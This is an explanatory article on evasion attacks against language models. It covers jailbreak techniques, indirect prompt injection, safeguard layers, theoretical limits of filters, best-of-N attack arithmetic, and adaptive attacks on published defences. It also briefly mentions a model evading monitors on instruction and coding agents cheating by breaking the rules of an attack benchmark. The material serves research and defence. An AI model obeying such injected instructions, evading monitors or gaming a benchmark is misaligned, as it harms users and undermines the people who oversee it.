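# Evasion attacks on language models and how developers test and repair their safeguards

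## What an evasion attack is and what it has to get past

An evasion attack is an input crafted to make a machine learning model do something its safeguards should prevent. The attack happens while the model is in use and does not change the model. Against a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is usually text, such as a forbidden question in disguise or an instruction hidden in a web page that the model reads for someone else. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or using a separate program to check its answers.

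Evasion differs from poisoning, the other large family of attacks on a model's behaviour, in when it happens. Developers train a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A poisoner interferes during training, by slipping corrupted examples into the data or tampering with the weights, and everyone who later uses the model gets the damaged version. An evasion attack happens after training and changes only the input, so it leaves no corrupted part for the developer to find and remove. The developer instead has to change a working model, or the filters around it, until the same input produces a different result. Backdoor attacks combine both approaches, since the attacker plants a trigger during training and includes it in an input later.

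### From spam filters to chatbots

Spammers were disguising suspicious words and padding their messages with harmless ones long before anyone attacked chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest known work on evasion to 1988 and the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that evade detection instead of guessing at them.

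One of the two papers, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017), studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, here "malicious" and "legitimate". The classifier computes a score g(x) for an input x and labels it legitimate if the score is below zero. An attacker starts with a malicious file x₀ and looks for the altered file x with the lowest g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max, which limits how much the new file may differ from the original. The attacker searches for it by following the slope of g downhill in small steps. Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest score because a designer could catch a file scoring just below zero by slightly lowering the threshold. They also added a term that favoured files resembling known legitimate ones, since a classifier's score is unreliable for inputs far from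 its training data. In their main test, on malware in PDF files, the attacker could add content but not remove it, and the classifiers were still easy to evade.

The attacker in that paper may alter test data but not training data, and later work kept this restriction. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, defines evasion as manipulating input data to get past a trained classifier at test time.

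NIST's taxonomy uses the word "evasion" only for attacks on predictive AI, meaning systems that output a label or a number. It divides attacks on generative AI, which produces text or images, into two other categories. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user, and a jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the system reads, such as a document or a web page. For generative AI, the taxonomy also adds "misuse enablement" to the attacker goals it lists for predictive AI, which are disrupting a service, corrupting its results and stealing private information. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problem that researchers had studied for a decade on classifiers. In its broad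 sense, "evasion attack" covers both.

Language models bring a new weakness. A chatbot receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved document as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text typed into a form as if it were a command.

### The layers of a deployed system

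A harmless, made-up example shows what an attack on a current chatbot has to get past. A publisher runs a chatbot for readers of a crime series. The model can read the manuscript of the next novel, but the publisher has forbidden it to name the murderer, and the model's developer protects that secret as strongly as it would protect instructions for a weapon. A reader then asks the chatbot who the murderer is.

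**Refusal training** happens before anyone uses the chatbot. People or other models grade a model's answers, and the training rewards it for declining forbidden requests. The chatbot then declines a forbidden question asked plainly, but the same question asked in a rare language or as part of a role-play may resemble nothing in the refusal training, even though the model still understands it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls such training the first line of defence and says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the refusal rate in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for the later GPT-6 Astra, which still failed to refuse about one in twelve requests.

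**An input filter** is a separate classifier that checks the prompt, and it can mistake a harmful request for a safe one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a design whose filter classified 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe. The design applied its extra protection only to prompts the filter flagged, and those 116 requests accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on it. A filter can also fail because no single piece of text reveals the request. Our reader might ask about one suspect's alibi per message and never mention the murderer. To catch such attempts, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters check the whole conversation.

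**An activation monitor** checks the model's internal values (activations) while it generates a reply. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes p = σ(w·a + b), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train their probe on scores averaged over consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so that one odd token does not get a whole reply flagged. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, such monitors are often harder to bypass than text filters because they depend on the model's own computation. A riddle may hide the murderer's name from a text filter, but the model still has to work out whom the riddle means. The probe is still a classifier, so it can miss what its examples did not cover.

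**A reasoning monitor** reads the working notes that many models write before they answer, so it depends on the model writing them candidly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model includes incriminating information in its notes less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also reports that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to, which doesn't show how often it would do so without that instruction.

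**An output filter** checks the reply, and an attacker's best chance of getting past it is to have the model reply in code. If the prompt has asked the model to refer to each suspect as a flower, a reply about tulips looks innocent to a filter that receives only the reply. Anthropic's testers found weaknesses of this kind in the company's earlier system, and Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. Human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, or roughly half the rate. That ratio is a loose estimate because attackers found only two weaknesses in the new system. The two systems also guarded different models, which the researchers think made little difference.

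**Account-level action** comes last. The provider can ban a user or, as OpenAI does for accounts it considers higher risk, make the model refuse a wider range of requests. But by the time the provider notices a pattern of abuse, the user may already have the information they wanted. They may also come back under another name, though identity checks make that harder.

Stacking these measures helps a great deal. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier Anthropic system, adding input and output filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. A further layer helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the others miss. If two layers each miss a tenth of attacks, one attack in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they miss the same attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters built from language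 models may share the weaknesses of the models they monitor.

An attack that gets past every filter can still yield a poor answer, because disguising the exchange can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues put a set of hard science questions to the model Claude Opus 4 through two attacks that split up the request and scrambled the answer, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

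Safeguards also affect legitimate users through over-refusal, which means refusing a request that deserved an answer. For example, a reader who asks whether the next novel is suitable for a twelve-year-old is refused because the question touches on the plot. Some over-refusal is deliberate. In a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block anyway, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. The rate can be low. The 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced that to 0.05%.

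### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

The reader who wants the ending is attempting a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and wants help that the developer has forbidden. Here the harm falls on the publisher, but it falls on the public when the forbidden help concerns weapons or malware.

Suppose instead that the reader asks the chatbot to summarise fan reviews from a website, and a reviewer has hidden a line in one of them telling any AI system to send the reader's email address to a stranger. This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker is a third party who may never speak to the chatbot, and the victim is usually the user. Injected instructions can also falsify a summary or stop a tool from working.

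Some safeguards against jailbreaking are poorly suited to prompt injection by a third party. Banning the user's account would punish the victim. A filter trained to recognise dangerous content may miss the attack, because sending an email is an ordinary act and only the source of the instruction makes it an attack. The terms can also be confusing. NIST and OpenAI both use "direct" prompt injection to describe a user trying to override the developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking and involves no third party.

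### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access to the weights ("white-box"), an attacker can calculate how any small change to the input would shift the output, much as Biggio and colleagues did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, has this access. With access to outputs and scores, an attacker can send queries and see the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, and so can tell whether a failed attempt came close. With access to outputs only, an attacker sees just the finished text, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

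Withholding weights and scores gives developers only limited protection, because an attacker can work out an input on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one, where it sometimes succeeds. Biggio and colleagues described a version of this in 2013, in which an attacker with limited knowledge trained a substitute classifier and attacked that. More access does not always make an attack better. Text comes in discrete words, and changing one can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, so Nasr and colleagues find that methods relying on gradients are still unreliable against language models and recommend methods that rewrite the text directly. Human experts routinely do better than the automated tools, even though they usually see only the model's outputs.

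### How testers set up and count attacks

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. It starts from a threat model, a description of who the attackers are, what they want, what they can see and what resources they have. Testers turn the threat model into a scenario they can run by specifying an attacker, a goal, a channel, a target system and a test of success. For instance, a reader with no special access wants the murderer's name and types into the chat window of the publisher's chatbot. The attack succeeds if the name appears in a form the reader can decode. An automated judge, itself a language model, often decides whether a response counts as a success. Conditions are the settings that testers vary between runs of one scenario, such as the model, the language, the number of turns, the tools available or the amount of reasoning allowed.

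Tests usually report an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 20 forbidden goals, and exactly one attempt works for each of ten goals. The rate is 1% per attempt and 50% per goal. The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but the arithmetic explains why OpenAI reports one of its jailbreak tests as a function of the attacker's budget, and counts the model as successful at *n* attempts only if it withstood all *n*.

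A static attack is fixed in advance, like a list of prompts that fooled earlier models. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. The choice of attack can change whether a defence appears to work. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

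A universal jailbreak is a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies set different thresholds for what counts. Cunningham and colleagues gave their attackers eight target questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer, and reported separately whether any attack got answers to all eight.

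Developers use these results to diagnose which attacks got through, repair the system and attack it again. Biggio and colleagues had already urged designers to find weaknesses before attackers did, measure the damage and devise countermeasures. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the repairs still hold. It also describes a new wave of automated red teaming and a team on call around the clock for new findings. Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and has drafted a five-level severity scale, which would help decide what to fix first.

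### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well safeguards hold comes from several kinds of source. Theoretical work can prove that some inputs must get through, but only under assumptions that a real product may not meet. Laboratory experiments test one defence at a time against a determined attacker. Standard test suites use less determined attacks so that many models can be tested on the same prompts. Simulated tasks do something similar for agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email, in settings where a planted instruction can do damage. Human testers find problems that automated methods miss, but their results depend on who took part and for how long. Field observation records real attacks, but only those that someone noticed. Case reports follow a single system through several rounds of repair, and are usually written by the company that built it. Policies, standards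 and laws show what developers have promised or are required to do, which may differ from what works.

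## Theory of why some inputs still get through

A model trained to refuse a forbidden question will usually refuse many rewordings of it, because models generalise from examples. Jailbreaks use rewordings that this generalisation does not cover. Researchers have explained these gaps with hypotheses about training, which experiments can test, and with theorems, which hold only for systems that meet their assumptions.

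### Where refusal training falls short

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two flaws in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that sets refusal against the other two. Suppose a reader of the crime series asks the publisher's chatbot to play an excitable fan who opens every reply by promising to tell all, and then asks who the murderer is. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because in the model's training text, people who promise to tell all generally go on to do so.

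Wei and colleagues tested this account by changing one element of an attack at a time. When they replaced an eager opening with a plain greeting, OpenAI's GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. A second attack banned the model's usual refusal phrases. When they reversed the rules to invite those phrases, the attack failed on every prompt.

Mismatched generalisation occurs because safety training is narrower than the training that teaches a model language. A model learns language from an enormous range of text, including some that teaches it Morse code and Pig Latin. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose. If our reader asks in Morse code who the murderer is, the model may understand the question without treating it as one it should refuse.

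Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the test prompts put to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023. They succeeded on all 32 prompts from the companies' own red teaming, even though safety training had specifically targeted those prompts. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy.

The ideas led to new attacks, which is stronger evidence for them than their fit with old ones. But they are so broad that a researcher can file almost any successful jailbreak under one or the other afterwards, which doesn't help a developer predict where the next gap will be. Developers can close a known gap by adding examples of it to the training, and the higher refusal rates of recent models suggest that they have closed many. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) looks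 for remaining gaps by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and reports support for mismatched generalisation. According to *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), earlier experiments suggest that successful attacks weaken the model's internal signals linked to refusal and make a harmful prompt look more like a harmless one to the model.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Scale does not resolve conflicting objectives, and it may give the model more abilities that its safety training never covered. They argued that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

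### Rare behaviours and longer prompts

Safety training usually makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring the behaviour out, however rare it has become.

One theory describes a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Suppose a chatbot learned to discuss novels from a million reviewers who keep endings secret and one who always reveals them. With no prompt, that one reviewer has little effect on the output. But a language model continues a text in the manner of its likely author. If the prompt consists of sentences that only the reviewer who reveals endings would write, that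 reviewer soon becomes the likelier author.

Each such sentence multiplies the odds in the gossip's favour by about e^β, where β measures how sharply the two sources differ per sentence. After *n* sentences the odds are roughly αe^(βn), and they become even when n = ln(1/α)/β. In the full theorem, Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad source's average score is always at or below some negative number γ. A prompt of (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

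The logarithm helps the attacker because the length of text needed grows slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer. A developer who makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only ln 1000, or about 6.9, to the sum in brackets. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for models in Meta's Llama family, so the extra training makes the attacker write between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences more.

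Other defences increase the length of text an attacker needs by different amounts. If the developer puts instructions to behave well at the start of every conversation, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. The model's refusals also force the attacker to write more, since they become part of the text the model continues. Generating *n* answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/β sentences to what the attacker must write.

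The assumptions are demanding. The bad source must keep a weight above zero, stay distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt grows, and behave badly whatever anyone types. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into such sources, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad source. They fed the copy's output to the original model, which turned disagreeable after about three sentences. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

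Eliciting a personality trait is a mild test. A useful answer to a dangerous technical question requires knowledge as well as willingness, and the theorem covers only willingness. It also applies only to the model, so a filter could still block the reply. In the experiments, β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the version before that training, an awkward result for developers. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

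### Filters weaker than the model

A filter has to check every message, so developers keep it small and fast. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will miss at least one harmful prompt.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver squares a number *r* *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number *n*. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't speed it up. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they made *n* by multiplying two secret primes. For example, if *n* = 7 × 11 = 77 and *t* = 10, the squarings raise *r* to the power 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can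 divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find a remainder of 4, and get the same answer from *r*⁴, which takes only two squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from *n*.

The attacker hides a forbidden question in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't. A filter might still block a message that looked like a string of random digits, so the attacker disguises the puzzle. A language model uses random numbers to help choose each word. The attacker has a model write an innocent request, such as one for a poem, but replaces the random numbers with the puzzle's digits. The result reads like any other request for a poem. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden question. A fast filter that could tell this request from a genuine one could also be used to tell the puzzle from random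 digits quickly, and the proof assumes that no fast method can do that.

The target in the proof is a model that Ball and colleagues designed to search its input for hidden puzzles and obey them, behaviour they concede may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that needs little compute and is guaranteed to work on every model, including models the filter's makers cannot inspect. It does not establish that any commercial chatbot will behave this way, so the Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result.

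Cruder versions work on real filters. The revised paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), reports a test of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on Llama Guard 2, a small filter from Meta. The filter let through 34% of them in plain text and 88% when they were encoded with a simple letter-shifting cipher. These figures count prompts that passed the filter, whether or not a model then gave a harmful answer. A developer could block anything that looks encoded, which would stop a plain cipher but not the disguised puzzle.

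Output filters are in a better position, because the designed model answers the hidden question openly and a filter that reads the answer could still catch it. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem for outputs, which applies even to filters more powerful than the model, but only where recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter has available. Their example of an answer whose harm is hard to judge is a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain kinds of customer. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, which is the case for a murderer's name in plain English.

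The theorems also do not rule out activation monitors, which can read the model's activations while it solves the puzzle. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs both access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. They do not prove that a monitor with both would succeed, and *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) conjectures that a related cryptographic barrier applies to such monitors.

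*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof, about defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. No such defence can leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and also make every output safe. If a prompt is changed gradually from safe to unsafe, the defence leaves it alone all the way to the edge of the safe region. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, the defence must leave the prompt on the edge alone too. That prompt is only marginally unsafe. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that harm rises steeply beyond the edge. They also list defences the proof does not cover, including refusal training, output filters and any classifier that simply blocks a prompt, and this list includes most of the layers described in the previous section.

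Two more papers start from the halting problem, the classic result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) derives limits on judging a model's outputs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) derives limits on approving AI agents. The second paper notes that exact evaluation is possible for finite models with inputs of fixed length. This helps little in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens.

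### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can get through with prompts that rarely work by making many attempts. If each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 51%.

Now suppose that half of the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2.8% of the time. A test with one attempt per request gives the same 1.4% average, so developers can't use it to distinguish this system from one where all requests are equally hard. After 50 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on 1 − 0.972⁵⁰, or 76%, of the breakable half, which is about 38% of all requests. By 500 attempts, the gap between the two systems has widened, with 99.9% of requests succeeding if all are equally hard and 50% if half are unbreakable.

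Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often an attacker can succeed through persistence alone. Their method makes random, trivial changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and keeps sending new versions until one works. They tried it on 159 harmful requests, counting an answer as a success if it gave any relevant help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000 attempts.

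Most of the successes depended partly on chance. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. The changes to the prompts still mattered, because repeatedly sending the unchanged request was much less successful.

The success rate S followed the curve −ln S ≈ aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. When S is close to 1, −ln S is close to the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded, so that share falls as a power of N. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate on text inputs after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

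A power law is puzzling at first, because the chance that a single request survives N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests do break at that exponential pace. The average falls more slowly because the easy requests break early and leave the hard ones behind. In the simplest case, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the share of requests still unbroken is

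∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1).

Suppose each request has a fixed probability *p* of succeeding on any one attempt. If *p* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one request in ten would still be refused after 9 attempts and one in a hundred after 99, so ten times as many attempts would leave about a tenth as many refused. For real requests, *p* clusters much closer to zero. After N attempts, the requests still refused are mostly those with *p* below about 1/N, so the number of such requests determines how fast the refused share falls. If the density of *p* near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), that share falls as N^(−b). With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve it. Schaeffer and colleagues also explain an exception that Hughes and colleagues had found. Every request to Llama 3 8B succeeded within the attempt budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the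 average, and the success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a large attack from a small one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a beta distribution to model how difficulty varies across requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a rival attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

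Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can be extended. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent grows slowly with N instead of staying constant. If so, a power law fitted to a small number of attempts will underestimate a very persistent attacker's success. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models whose safeguards failed most often. Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 attempts from the first 100, though only for open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

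All of this assumes that the attempts differ. If an attacker resends an identical prompt to a filter that always gives the same verdict, a thousand attempts are no better than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a defence in which the model judges a request and answers it in a single reply, so each new attempt also gets a new verdict. On one model, this defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate filter stopped 95.6%. Yet when the attacker had 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, 12 requests got past the first defence and 10 got past the filter. If the misses had been spread evenly across the requests, about 18 would have got past the first defence and about 99 past the filter. The filter's misses were evidently concentrated on a few requests, and repeated misses on the same request did not add to the number that got through. The paper recommends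 screening requests in a separate step with a fixed verdict, but it did not measure how that would affect speed or over-refusal.

### What an attack costs to find

A proof that a harmful prompt exists does not guarantee that an attacker can find it. Wolf and colleagues built their prompts by sampling from a badly behaved copy of the target model, and an outsider cannot make such a copy of a closed model. Ball and colleagues can produce their prompts with little computation, but only for a model designed to follow them.

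Some inputs that would get past a model's safeguards are hard to find. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, searched for token strings that trigger harmful output without containing any meaningful request, and found this harder than ordinary jailbreaking. Meaning seems to help the attacker, perhaps because it narrows the search.

Attackers also need fewer queries when each reply reveals more information. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a minimum number of queries, log(1/ε)/I, where ε is the attacker's permitted error rate and I is the information revealed by each reply. An error rate of one in a thousand requires about 10 bits, which takes at least 1,000 queries at a hundredth of a bit per reply, or 20 at half a bit. In the paper's experiments, showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its token probabilities cut the typical number of queries from thousands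 to tens. A developer who hides this information can therefore make attacks take more queries, even if the same harmful prompts still work.

The number of attempts an attack needs also varies greatly from one request to the next. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes an automated attack that revises its prompt after each failure. The attack needed a median of 2 rounds and a mean of 16.9 against MiMo-7B-RL, a small reasoning model, but the hardest request took 926. A tester who stopped after 100 rounds would have recorded that request as safe.

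## Laboratory experiments with attackers who adapt

Researchers test how quickly someone could get past a defence by attacking it, studying why each attempt failed and revising the attack. Most automated attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker writes several candidate inputs, scores the results of trying them on the target, selects the best candidates and uses them to write the next batch.

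Suppose an automated attacker is built to make the publisher's chatbot name the murderer. Its first eight prompts all fail, but one of them gets the chatbot to reveal that the murderer appears in the second chapter. The attacker keeps that prompt and writes eight variations on it. A static test with the same eight prompts would have stopped after recording eight failed attacks.

The loop depends on a score that separates near misses from hopeless attempts. If the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and none has, it can do little better than guess. In one attack by Nasr and colleagues, a second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. Such scores can mislead. When the goal was to make the target write a certain phrase, an attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times in its input, because language models tend to continue repeated text. This raised the score without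 revealing anything about the defence, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes to try. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens *x* to a forbidden request *q* and looks for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase *y*. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, write the quantity that GCG minimises as

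L(x) = −log p(y | q ⊕ x),

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. At each step, the attacker uses the model's weights to estimate which token replacements would lower L, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. GCG thus automates the eager-opening attack that Wei and colleagues studied. It needs the weights and a great deal of computing. The original version tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. The strings usually look like gibberish, so some filters look for improbable text.

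Search-based attacks use a language model to rewrite the input. In PAIR, another method from 2023, one model writes an attack in ordinary prose and revises it after each reply from the target, so the method needs only the text a chatbot's user can see. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR by developing several revisions at once and dropping the weakest. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a varied pool of promising attacks and uses a model to improve samples from it. They allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

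Reinforcement-learning attacks also train the attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' version, an attacking model makes five tries per session and receives the target's output and a score after each. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights to make the behaviour from its best sessions more likely. This requires control of the attacking model's weights but not the target's, although some scores used the target's token probabilities. Training uses most of the compute. Against one defence, the attacker did badly until it found a few inputs that partly worked, which it quickly refined into a reliable attack.

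People run the same loop by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text. People write attacks slowly, but they don't need the model's weights or a numerical score. Some attacks, such as the many-shot attack Anthropic described in 2024, work without any loop. The user fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

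*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG, which uses gradients, with TAP, which uses search, on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded in 45.2% of trials with TAP and 24.1% with GCG. A TAP run took 2.4 hours, and a GCG run took 21.9 hours. The gradients may not have helped, since when the researchers chose replacement tokens at random on two of the four groups of tasks, the attack succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with 25% for standard GCG.

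GCG's strings also transferred poorly to other companies' models. Hofer and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The attacks succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Practising on a small open-weight model therefore seems to help an attacker much less against a leading closed model than the early work on GCG suggested.

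Better algorithms can still make gradient-based attacks effective against open-weight models. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and had them write, test and revise new ones. The best new method made MetaSecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection, write a chosen word on all 50 test instructions. The best published method succeeded on 82%, even after automated tuning. The agents had developed the new method on smaller, unrelated models. These results aren't comparable with those on AgentDojo, because making a model write one word is much easier than making it use a tool with the right details. In a separate experiment, the agents' attacks got up to 80% of 40 harmful requests past an open-weight filter from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The agents mostly recombined published ideas.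 In one run, they began to cheat after about 95 attempts, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed.

### Attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences of four kinds: instructions added to the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on a secret. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and followed the original evaluation as closely as they could. They tested jailbreaks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For prompt injection they used 80 AgentDojo scenarios or simpler tests of whether planted text could change a model's answer.

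The clearest comparison is between the seven defences run on AgentDojo with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the genetic search. The last column gives the median for the scenarios that the search broke.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Queries to first success |
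|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text in a prompt and tells the model not to obey instructions in it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A common successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the attack appears to serve that request. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a protective prompt that its designers had optimised against known attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded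 on 98% of attempts against it, and GCG on 96%.

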